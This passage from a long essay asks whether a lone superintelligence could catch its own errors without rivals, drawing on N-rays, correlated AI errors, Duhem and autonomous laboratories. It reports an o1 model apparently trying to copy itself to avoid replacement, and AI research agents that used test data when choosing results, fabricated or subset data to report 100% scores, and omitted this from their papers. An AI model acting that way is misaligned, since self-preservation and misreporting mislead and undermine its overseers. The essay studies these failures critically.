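6. Humans won't be able to follow an advanced AI's reasoning quickly or clearly enough to judge it.
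7. So AI systems should compete to find each other's mistakes, with rewards for those that succeed.

Brin's (2026) model is the courtroom, where we deal with clever lawyers by setting other lawyers against them. He calls this sort of mutual accountability the only method that ever tamed human predators.

The evidence for the fifth step is thin. Brin cites a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to copy itself elsewhere when it thought it might be replaced. That shows an AI resisting replacement, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to being told it was wrong. The comparison with lawyers also leaves out the judge. Two lawyers can expose each other's tricks because a court decides between them and can enforce its decision, but according to Brin's sixth step, humans would struggle to judge between two superintelligences. Brin answers that the rivals would have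 an incentive to get better at explaining the choices to us.

The argument also depends on its second step. Brin allows that huge numbers of people sometimes share a delusion, and then mutual criticism won't help unless somebody doesn't share it. His advice is for people who could still prevent a singleton. Once one exists, it might agree that it probably has delusions and still be unable to tell which of its beliefs are delusions.

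### The physicist who removed the prism

The N-ray affair is perhaps the historical case that best supports Brin and Popper. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, was studying X-rays when he noticed that a small electric spark seemed to get brighter. He attributed this to a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He claimed to detect the rays by watching faint sparks and glowing screens in a darkened room. He also claimed to bend them with an aluminium prism, spread them into a spectrum and measure their wavelengths.

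Blondlot repeated these experiments many times, and they kept confirming his theory. Dozens of other researchers, most of them French, reported seeing the rays too, and some said that nerves and muscles emitted them. Several leading physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing.

Robert Wood, an American physicist who had also failed to see N-rays, visited Nancy in September 1904. While the room was dark, he secretly removed the prism from the apparatus. The measurements came out the same as before, even with nothing to bend the rays. In another demonstration, the observer reported that a steel file, which supposedly emitted N-rays, made a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, and the observer still reported the effect. Wood described the visit in *Nature* that month, and interest in N-rays collapsed almost everywhere outside France, then more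 slowly inside it.

An outsider found in a day an error that experimenters had missed for more than a year. Repeating the experiments had not helped, because observers who expected a brighter screen saw one each time. Repetition by other people had not helped much either, since many who confirmed N-rays worked in other laboratories and had no loyalty to Blondlot's apparatus, but strained to see the same faint glow with the same expectation.

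Wood made his discovery with a simple experiment. A defender of the lone experimenter can say that Blondlot could have had an assistant or a machine remove the prism at random, much as physicists now hide results from themselves in a blind analysis. Blondlot had no doubts, so he didn't. A French science magazine later proposed a test in which he would try to tell a sealed box containing an N-ray source from one without it. He refused, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

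Wood never persuaded Blondlot that N-rays did not exist. Physics recovered because everybody else could read Wood's letter and stop working on N-rays, whatever Blondlot thought. A singleton is like a Blondlot who makes the decisions for every laboratory. If a visitor removed the prism, the work would stop only if Blondlot was convinced, and the evidence did not convince him in 1904.

### How much does a second checker add?

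Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. If they are exact copies, they always miss the same errors, so the second is no use and both miss 10%. For cases in between, let *q* be the rate at which each checker misses errors and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then the chance that both miss an error is

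*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

At a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss an error | Chance that the second misses an error the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A worse second checker can be more useful than a better one if its misses are more independent of the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second independently misses 30%, both will miss only 3%. Both would miss 5.5% if the second were as good as the first but their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

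Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem if they share a blind spot. Suppose no checker can see 5% of the errors, and each independently misses about one in nineteen of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors, two together miss about 5.3%, and ten together miss 5%. If the checkers were fully independent and each missed 10%, ten together would miss one error in ten billion.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares testing a memory by consulting the same memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its news is true. The copies would agree even if the news were false, because they all came off the same press.

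Language models from different companies share more mistakes than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, which 349 models had answered, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

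These percentages can't go straight into the formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They do show how mistakes can get past a checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. That is discouraging for Brin's argument, because the rival AIs would have to be very capable.

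Later work on other tasks has found much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the others could outvote it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If those numbers are comparable, a second person is a much more useful check than a second model. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so not all of the correlation comes from shared bias.

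Extreme values can also inflate the measured correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.83, which fell to about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

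Some questions are hard for everyone. In the tests in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), differences in question difficulty and model accuracy were enough to predict joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independence would. Mixing models doesn't remove this shared difficulty, but it helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI-written software, cites a finding that combining models made their failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict.

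All these models learned largely from the same human writing. Superintelligent rivals that had spent years acting in different parts of the world might make much more varied mistakes, but nobody can measure that yet.

### Can instruments disagree instead?

A lone experimenter can accept this arithmetic, since the formula doesn't require a checker to have a mind. If a second check is valuable because it differs from the first, the experimenter can use instruments that work in different ways, as when ICARUS checked OPERA's neutrino timings with a different clock.

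The French physicist Jean Perrin persuaded many doubters that atoms exist by comparing different kinds of measurement. In the years before the First World War, he gathered more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Some came from the jiggling of tiny grains in water, others from radioactivity or the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been unlikely if atoms did not exist. Perrin could see what the agreement meant without a hostile colleague to tell him, but he relied on methods that several other physicists had devised.

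Crusoe could solve his timing problem too. A camera and a clock that recorded the star's passage automatically would have no human reaction time, so he could find his own delay by comparing the recording with his notes. Popper is right that astronomers found the effect because observers disagreed, but that isn't the only possible way to find it.

The same mind still has to decide which instruments to build and how to interpret their readings. In the early 1980s, software processing a NASA satellite's ozone measurements over Antarctica flagged very low values as probable errors, because nobody expected ozone to fall that far. British scientists who had been measuring from the ground for decades announced the ozone hole in 1985, and NASA's data then confirmed it. NASA's team had been looking into the flagged values and might well have found the hole without them. But the satellite's readings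 were correct, and a better satellite would not have changed what people expected.

Rivals, unlike instruments, have a motive to look for faults. Wood went to Nancy because he suspected that N-rays didn't exist, and a competitor who would gain from a singleton's failure has a reason to look for the faults the singleton is least inclined to look for. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made the stronger claim that some tests become possible only once somebody has a rival theory. A singleton could imitate a rival's motive by rewarding part of itself for finding faults, which might work well for faults it already considers possible. But if it trained the fault-finder on its own beliefs, the two would probably miss mostly the same faults, and the fault-finder's agreement would add little independent evidence that the singleton was right.

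### Feedback that only people can give

Some mistakes are about other people. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI shut in a data centre could not become superintelligent at most things, however well it did AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI would improve its test scores without getting better at what the tests were supposed to measure.

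Reed reasons that skill requires practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. For instance, there is plenty of writing about negotiation but hardly any record of the steps successful negotiators take. Learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples. Simulation won't supply them either, because an AI that has never done a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Reed warns that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that an automatic grader accepts on a well-known coding test.

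Reed's point about markets matters most for a singleton. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce some market data, because the data doesn't exist until people make choices. For example, the price at which a new product will sell depends on what millions of buyers do when they see it, and many of them don't yet know what they will do. Reed takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had it earlier.

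Reed discusses how an AI gains abilities, not how it finds its errors, and admits that some of the claims are guesses. But the argument also applies to errors about people. A singleton that is wrong about what its subjects will buy, grow or put up with may have no way to find out except by dealing with them.

Buyers can refuse a product without being able to overrule the seller. They are subjects of the seller's experiment rather than rivals, so their role doesn't show that a superintelligence needs rivals. The economist Oskar Lange gave a similar answer to Mises in the 1930s. He proposed that a central planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when goods ran short and lowering it when they piled up unsold. Hayek replied that a board would be too slow and would miss what people know about their own circumstances. A superintelligence might be fast enough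 to overcome much of that objection.

The singleton would still have to leave people free to refuse. If a farmer is too frightened to turn down its new seed, no unsold seed will pile up, and the singleton will conclude that the price is right.

Mistakes about opponents are harder to correct by experiment. Reed describes spending weeks planning for a board game of war and diplomacy, only for the plans to fail within minutes because the other players do things nobody foresaw. Only real opponents can expose that kind of mistake, and a singleton has none. It could wrongly believe for centuries that its defences were excellent. If no opponent appeared, it would lose only the resources it spent on them, but if one arrived from beyond its territory, the singleton might not survive the first real test of its defences.

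## Can a lone experimenter find the flaws in its own experiments?

The OPERA physicists checked their equipment for faults because their neutrinos seemed to break a well-tested law. Blondlot saw no need to check his equipment because his results agreed with his theory of N-rays. A singleton would have to decide whether to check its own equipment after each experiment. If a result surprised it, either the theory or the equipment might be at fault, and it would have no rival to argue with about which.

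### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment can test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with other assumptions, including theories of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't show which.

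Duhem's best-known example is about light. Newton thought light consisted of particles, and his theory implied that it should travel faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and most physicists concluded that the particle theory was wrong. Duhem argued that Foucault had shown only that a group of assumptions could not all be true, so somebody could have kept the particles and changed the account of the forces acting on them. Physicists now describe light as made of particles, but of a different kind from the ones Newton proposed.

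Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is ill from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece.

Astronomers in this position have guessed both rightly and wrongly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later blamed another unseen planet for Mercury's odd orbit, but nobody ever found it, because this time Newton's law was wrong.

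Probabilities show how the blame might be divided. Suppose the singleton is 95% sure of its theory of how aerosol particles grow and 80% sure that its satellite measures them correctly. A prediction that depends on both turns out wrong. If the two doubts are independent, and the wrong result is equally likely whichever assumption is false, the possibilities look like this:

| | Chance before the result | Chance after it |
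|---|---|---|
| Theory true, satellite working | 76% | 0% |
| Theory true, satellite faulty | 19% | 79% |
| Theory false, satellite working | 4% | 17% |
| Theory false, satellite faulty | 1% | 4% |

The singleton is still 79% sure of its theory and now thinks the satellite is probably broken. If it had started out 99.9% sure of the theory, it would still be 99.5% sure. An overconfident experimenter can therefore reason correctly and still explain away a failed prediction.

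The singleton can do much better by checking the satellite first. If those checks make it 99.9% sure that the satellite works, the same failed prediction reduces its confidence in the theory from 95% to about 2%. It can do this without a rival, as long as it can test the satellite without assuming the theory is true.

Duhem thought logic could not settle when to give up a theory, so physicists had to rely on good sense. He added that a physicist must therefore be an impartial judge as well as a skilled experimenter. A singleton would be judging its own theories.

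### Judging the instrument by the answer

Checking the instrument first can be hard when nobody knows what it should show. Joseph Weber, an American physicist, tried to detect gravitational waves decades before LIGO. He hung large aluminium bars that should vibrate slightly as a wave passed, and from 1969 he reported that bars in Maryland and near Chicago were vibrating at the same moments. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing.

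The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of these physicists, described their difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). A good detector finds waves if there are any, but the physicists needed a good detector to learn whether there were any. Someone who believed in the waves could dismiss the other groups' detectors for missing them, and someone who didn't could dismiss Weber's for finding them. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He concluded that experiment alone did not end the dispute, and that reputations and persuasion helped.

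The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed. He pointed out that experimenters can calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. Before using a spectrometer on an unknown substance, for example, they can check that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. Weber's critics gave their bars small pushes of known strength and found that their method of analysis detected the pushes much better than his did. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble these pushes. Some critics then also analysed their own data with his method, and still found no waves.

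Weber also reported that one of his bars had vibrated at the same times as another group's bar. It later emerged that the two groups had recorded their times in different time zones, so the events he had matched were about four hours apart. His method could find coincidences between unrelated events, so finding one was not good evidence that the events were related.

Collins replied to Franklin that somebody still has to decide whether an artificial push is similar enough to a gravitational wave. That is a fair point about phenomena nobody has ever produced or observed. But Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger, because the mistake over time zones was a mistake whether or not the waves existed.

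A single agent could make all of Franklin's checks. It could push the bar, change the method of analysis and compare the clocks. But Weber learned of his worst errors from other people, who had their own detectors and doubted his.

### A sensor that misses most failures

The singleton's valve trials show what a bad instrument can do to a severe test. With a perfect sensor, a valve that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 trials without a recorded failure. Suppose that the sensor misses 99 of every 100 failures. The chance of recording a failure in any one trial is now 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, so the chance of a clean record is

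(1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A singleton that trusts the sensor might respond by running more trials. After *n* clean trials, it can use the common rule of thumb that the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time.

| Trials | Actual failures, on average | Recorded failures, on average | Chance of a clean record | Failure rate the singleton infers |
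|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.05 | 95% | below 0.6%, if the record is clean |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 61% | below 0.06%, if the record is clean |
| 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.7% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | about 0.01% |

Longer trials eventually record some failures, but they don't bring the singleton any closer to the true failure rate. After a million trials, its estimate is precise but a hundred times too low. If its aircraft open their valves a million times a year, it will expect about 100 failures and get 10,000.

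The singleton would learn much more by testing the sensor, as Mayo recommends. Of 100 valves known to leak, a good sensor would report nearly all, while this one would report about one. It could then divide the recorded failure rate of 0.01% by the sensor's 1% detection rate to get the true failure rate, 1%.

This works only if the planted leaks resemble the real ones, which was Weber's point about the pushes. Suppose the singleton drills small holes in valves and tests them in a warm hangar, while the real failures happen when valves freeze at −60°C. A sensor could detect every drilled hole but miss every frozen valve. The singleton would then pass the sensor and become more confident in a wrong number.

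The singleton could protect itself by allowing for a bad sensor. If it gives that a 10% chance, then a valve with a 1% failure rate has about a 10% chance of a clean record in 500 trials, instead of 0.7%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the doubt about the sensor. With ten times as many trials, the chance of a clean record would still be about 6%, so the singleton would do better to spend the money on the sensor than on more trials.

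### How wrong are published error bars?

Ten percent is a guess, and physicists have to make similar guesses whenever they publish a measurement. The error bar is meant to show how far the result might be from the truth. Averaging can't remove a bias that every reading shares, so the error bar has to allow for it. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) point out in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* that this allowance always involves some personal judgement.

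They compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. A 98% interval should miss the true value 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the intervals missed. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces their graph of speed-of-light measurements from 1875 to 1958, which zigzag towards the modern value.

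Physicists still judge their own uncertainty better than most people do. In psychological studies, the true answer typically falls outside people's 98% confidence ranges 20–45% of the time.

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge shows how such an error can survive. His 1913 value was about 0.6% too low, roughly three times his stated margin of error, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. He timed tiny oil drops as they fell and rose, and since every drop moved through the same air, timing more of them could not have exposed the mistake. Physicists found it around 1930, after measurements with X-rays and crystals, which did not depend on the air's viscosity, gave a higher charge.

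The researchers who made these measurements were overconfident, even though they had competitors who could read their papers and had every reason to find fault. A better or different instrument often eventually corrected the measurements. A singleton would have to think of building such an instrument even when its existing results agreed with each other.

A singleton could also learn from its own record. If errors follow a bell curve and 14% of its 98% intervals have missed, its error bars should be about 1.6 times as wide. The error bars in the worst of Henrion and Fischhoff's sets should have been about four times as wide. But this only helps with measurements that somebody has later improved on. A singleton cooling a planet for the first time would have no such record.

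### Machines that run their own experiments

The nearest thing to a lone experimenter today is a laboratory that chooses its own experiments, carries them out and grades the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes one, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Machine learning models chose recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other models compared this scattering pattern with the one predicted for the target compound. If less than half of the product seemed to be the target, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

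The paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that there were no new materials. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 results they counted as claimed successes.

The most common error, in 24 of the 36, concerned the order of the atoms. The calculations had predicted crystals in which metals such as magnesium and nickel each occupied their own positions. Chemists already knew of crystals with the same metals mixed at random, and there was no evidence that the A-Lab had made the ordered version. For some pairs of elements, such as tin and antimony, the two versions produce nearly identical X-ray patterns. In 18 cases the expected pattern also matched the measured one very poorly, and three of the compounds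 were already in the standard database. Five products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues objected to the A-Lab team's reasoning as well as its results. The team had looked for evidence of the material it hoped to find, without properly testing whether known materials could explain the same diffraction pattern. This was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, because the claim to have made a new material might have passed even if the sample was a known compound.

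In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data and reanalysed the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and outside reviewers checked this work. In the corrected paper, they also count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. So the A-Lab may have identified its products more reliably than its critics thought, but the paper no longer claims 41 new materials.

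Leeman and colleagues worked from data points traced from the published graphs. The A-Lab had the original measurements, so a better analyst inside the laboratory could have found the same problems. The A-Lab team did its full reanalysis after other chemists complained.

Something similar seems to have happened with MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for designing materials. The 2026 preprint *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* identifies the compound meant to demonstrate the tool as one that chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. Human chemists make many mistakes of this general kind too. *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2026) puts the share of materials analyses with errors at 20–30%.

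Some flaws are harder to see because they arise when the experimenter chooses which results to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. Researchers in this field set some data aside for a final test. They are supposed to choose their best method before looking at the test scores, because otherwise they may pick a method that scored well by luck.

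Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished projects and let it choose which one to report. They then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst results in training and validation had the best score on the test. After the switch, The AI Scientist v2 chose that project 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. Both systems let the test data influence a choice they should have made without it, much like the hormone researchers who picked the best of 20 factors.

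In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so that no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. Three of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had used only part of the data or made up its own, rather than training on the test data. The finished papers sometimes did not mention that the data had been changed. The deliberate errors exposed the problem, just as a planted leak would expose a faulty leak sensor.

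A separate language model then looked for such faults. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the code and full logs as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. This is somewhat encouraging for the lone experimenter, which would have its own code and logs, while an outside critic might see only the paper.

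The models behind these systems are old by now, but a more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), suggests that finding a fault may not be enough. It gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

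The agents had been warned about problems in their papers. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself, and in about fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. For instance, one agent tried six statistics without success and concluded that no statistic of that kind would work. The AI reviewer pointed out that six failures did not establish this, and the human reviewer called the conclusion a huge leap.

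The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools they consulted.

Dishonesty doesn't seem to have been the problem. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and both agents gave up their more exciting claims when early tests went against them. When a new experiment seemed to reverse one agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

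The study is small. Its human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the two questions. The results also don't show how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Still, the agents received sound criticism from inside their own system and didn't act on it. A singleton's own inspectors would lack a journal's power to refuse to publish a paper until its author fixes the problem.

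### Experimenting on a country

Popper wanted governments to experiment too, but on a small scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he recommended changing one institution at a time, watching what happened and adjusting it. He called this piecemeal social engineering and compared it to the way engineers improve a machine. If a government reforms its schools, taxes and farms at once and harvests then fall, it can't tell which reform was responsible. After a single small change, it has a better chance of finding the cause and can more easily undo the damage.

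Popper expected large plans to go wrong because people don't behave as the planners intend. The planners then have to improvise, or try to change the people to fit the plan. That takes enormous power, and Popper, like Brin, thought that rulers with so much power tend to silence the critics they need.

A singleton could follow much of this advice. It would have no election to win, so it could try a new tax in one town for 20 years before extending it. But small trials can also mislead. If one district pays more for grain, farmers in the next district will send theirs across the border, and the first district's harvest will seem to have risen. Some policies, such as a new currency, hardly work until nearly everyone adopts them.

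In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 local policy experiments that China's central government had started since 1980. In more than 80% of them, the test sites were economically more developed than the rest of the country. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to the different incentives of officials at different levels of government.

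Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and nobody could supply the same effort everywhere when a policy became national. The central government didn't fully allow for either problem. It therefore learned the wrong lesson from some of its experiments, which affected its choice of national policies.

A made-up example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a reform raises incomes by 3% in rich counties, which can afford to run it well, and lowers them by 1% in the others. If a fifth of counties are rich and the trial takes place only there, the government will expect a gain of 3%. Over all counties, the average effect is

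0.2 × 3% − 0.8 × 1% = −0.2%

The trial would have measured its own counties perfectly well and still have led to a policy that made the average county poorer.

A singleton could avoid the first problem by choosing the places at random, which might be easier for it than for a government that has to bargain with its provinces. Random choice would not solve the second problem, because officials who know they are in a trial can still work harder than usual, and a singleton that rewards success gives them a reason to. It could replace them with machines that have no careers, or keep the trial secret from them. But it would have to suspect the problem first, and the officials who understood it best would benefit from keeping quiet.

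### One planet and no control

An experiment on the whole climate would have no untreated region to compare with. Aerosols in the stratosphere spread around the world, so the singleton could not cool one half of the planet and leave the other exactly as it was.

Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that geoengineering can't be truly tested without full-scale use. A small release can show how the first droplets form, but not how they grow when aircraft keep adding gas to an existing cloud, because the cloud would not stay in one place. They thought the programme would have to be large and run for about a decade to distinguish its effect on the climate from ordinary weather, and by then it might have disrupted food production for a great many people.

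Some rough arithmetic shows why it would take so long. Suppose that the average temperature of the planet varies naturally by about 0.1°C from one year to the next. If the singleton compares *n* years with aerosols to *n* years without them, the typical error in the difference is

0.1°C × √(2/*n*)

The singleton needs eight years with aerosols and eight without for a cooling of 0.1°C to be twice as large as this error. For a cooling of 0.05°C, it needs 32 of each. Local rainfall varies much more. If a region's rain changes by 20% from year to year, a permanent loss of 5% would take 128 years with aerosols and 128 without to stand out as clearly. In reality it would probably take longer, because neighbouring years tend to resemble each other and other influences on the climate would change during the experiment.

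A patient singleton might be willing to wait 128 years, but farmers in that region would have been short of rain from the start. It could learn faster by using a larger dose, but that would do more harm if it was wrong.

The usual substitute for a second planet is a computer model. Researchers run it with and without the aerosols and compare both runs with the real world. But the singleton would then be relying on the model to work out what would have happened without the aerosols, and errors in the model are part of what it wants to find. If the model wrongly predicts a drought in a world without aerosols, the singleton will credit the aerosols with preventing it. This is Duhem's problem again, and here there is no equivalent of the leaking valve. Past eruptions can help to calibrate the model, but each released its gas in a single burst, while the programme would release gas continuously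 for decades.

A singleton could at least compare two ways of life directly by building both. But if Tivy's Palladium essay is right that the two would become political factions, their rivalry would spoil the experiment. Each might well sabotage the other, so the winner might simply be better at fighting, and both would have reasons to falsify their own results. The singleton could prevent this by keeping both settlements small and weak, but it would then again have to guess how either would work for a whole planet.

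## What if the right explanation was never considered?

After Foucault's experiment seemed to refute Newton's particles of light, most physicists accepted the only other theory they had, that light is a wave. Duhem thought this step was unsafe too. He asked whether we can ever claim that no other hypothesis is imaginable (quoted in Konstantinou, 2022, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*). Physicists now explain light with quantum theory, which nobody in 1850 had thought of.

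Philosophers use the term eliminative inference for accepting a theory because its competitors have failed. Its reliability depends on how complete the list of competitors is. A mechanic who has ruled out the battery and the starter motor can reasonably conclude that the fuel pump has failed, because mechanics know nearly everything that stops a car. Nobody has a similarly complete list of explanations for what happens in the stratosphere, so a singleton could calibrate its instruments, analyse the results honestly and still be choosing between two wrong answers.

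### Theories nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists working on fundamental questions have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Later scientists thought of those theories and adopted them. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

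Much of Stanford's evidence comes from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the theory by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and their young showed no sign of the transfusions. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in the blood.

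The German biologist August Weismann later argued that the inherited material passes down separately from the rest of the body. But he assumed that skin cells differ from liver cells because they receive different shares of it. He doesn't seem to have considered that nearly every cell might keep the whole set and use only part. In the early 1890s Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. Defenders of the theory repaired it to fit this unwelcome result by proposing that cells could also carry a reserve supply of the material.

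*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) discusses the criticism that a scientist can fail to think of a theory without science as a whole failing to. For example, Gregor Mendel published his work on peas in 1866, while Darwin was still working on his particle theory of heredity, but hardly anyone saw its importance until 1900. This reply is hard to apply to a lone experimenter, since it relies on a community to think of what one member misses. However, a superintelligence would probably have read Mendel's paper soon after it was published.

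Ruhmkorff also objects that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories we accept now have plausible competitors we haven't thought of. Past failures may be a poor guide if scientists have since become better at searching, and a superintelligence would presumably be better still. We can't work out from Stanford's argument how much better it would need to be.

In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) argues instead that we should trust only the best-supported parts of a theory, which often survive when scientists replace the rest. Newton's law of gravity is strictly false, but engineers can still use it to send a spacecraft to Mars.

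A singleton that had never thought of relativity could manage surprisingly well. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, enough to throw off distances by about 11 km a day. The singleton would measure the drift and subtract it without knowing why it happened. But the same correction would make a clock on the International Space Station less accurate, because clocks there lose about 25 microseconds a day. The singleton could measure that too, and build up a table of corrections for different orbits. Experiment can repair a prediction without supplying the explanation, but the repair is reliable only near the conditions somebody has measured.

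### Becoming certain of a false belief

A Bayesian agent can only divide its confidence among the hypotheses it considers. If all of them are false, more evidence may make it very sure of one.

Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and the agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 70%. It starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, the odds in favour of 50% are

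(0.5/0.7)⁵⁵⁰ × (0.5/0.3)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1

The agent is now almost perfectly certain of something false. A different prior would hardly have helped. Even if it had started out thinking 70% was a million times more likely, the odds would still be 3 × 10¹³ to 1 in favour of 50%.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this happens quite generally. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent's confidence piles up on whichever hypotheses come closest to the truth. For this coin, the distance between the truth and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability *p* is

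0.55 × ln(0.55/*p*) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/(1 − *p*))

That comes to 0.005 for 50% and 0.050 for 70%. The agent settles on 50% because 0.005 is smaller, and the updating rule does not check whether 0.005 is small enough.

The dividing line is at about 60.3% heads. With a coin that lands heads 61% of the time, the agent would eventually become certain of 70%. Very close to the line, chance determines the result, so two agents watching different tosses of the same coin could reach opposite answers, each with odds of thousands to one. If they compared results, they would have good reason to suspect that both were wrong. A single agent could get the same warning by splitting its tosses into two halves and analysing them separately.

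### Noticing that nothing fits

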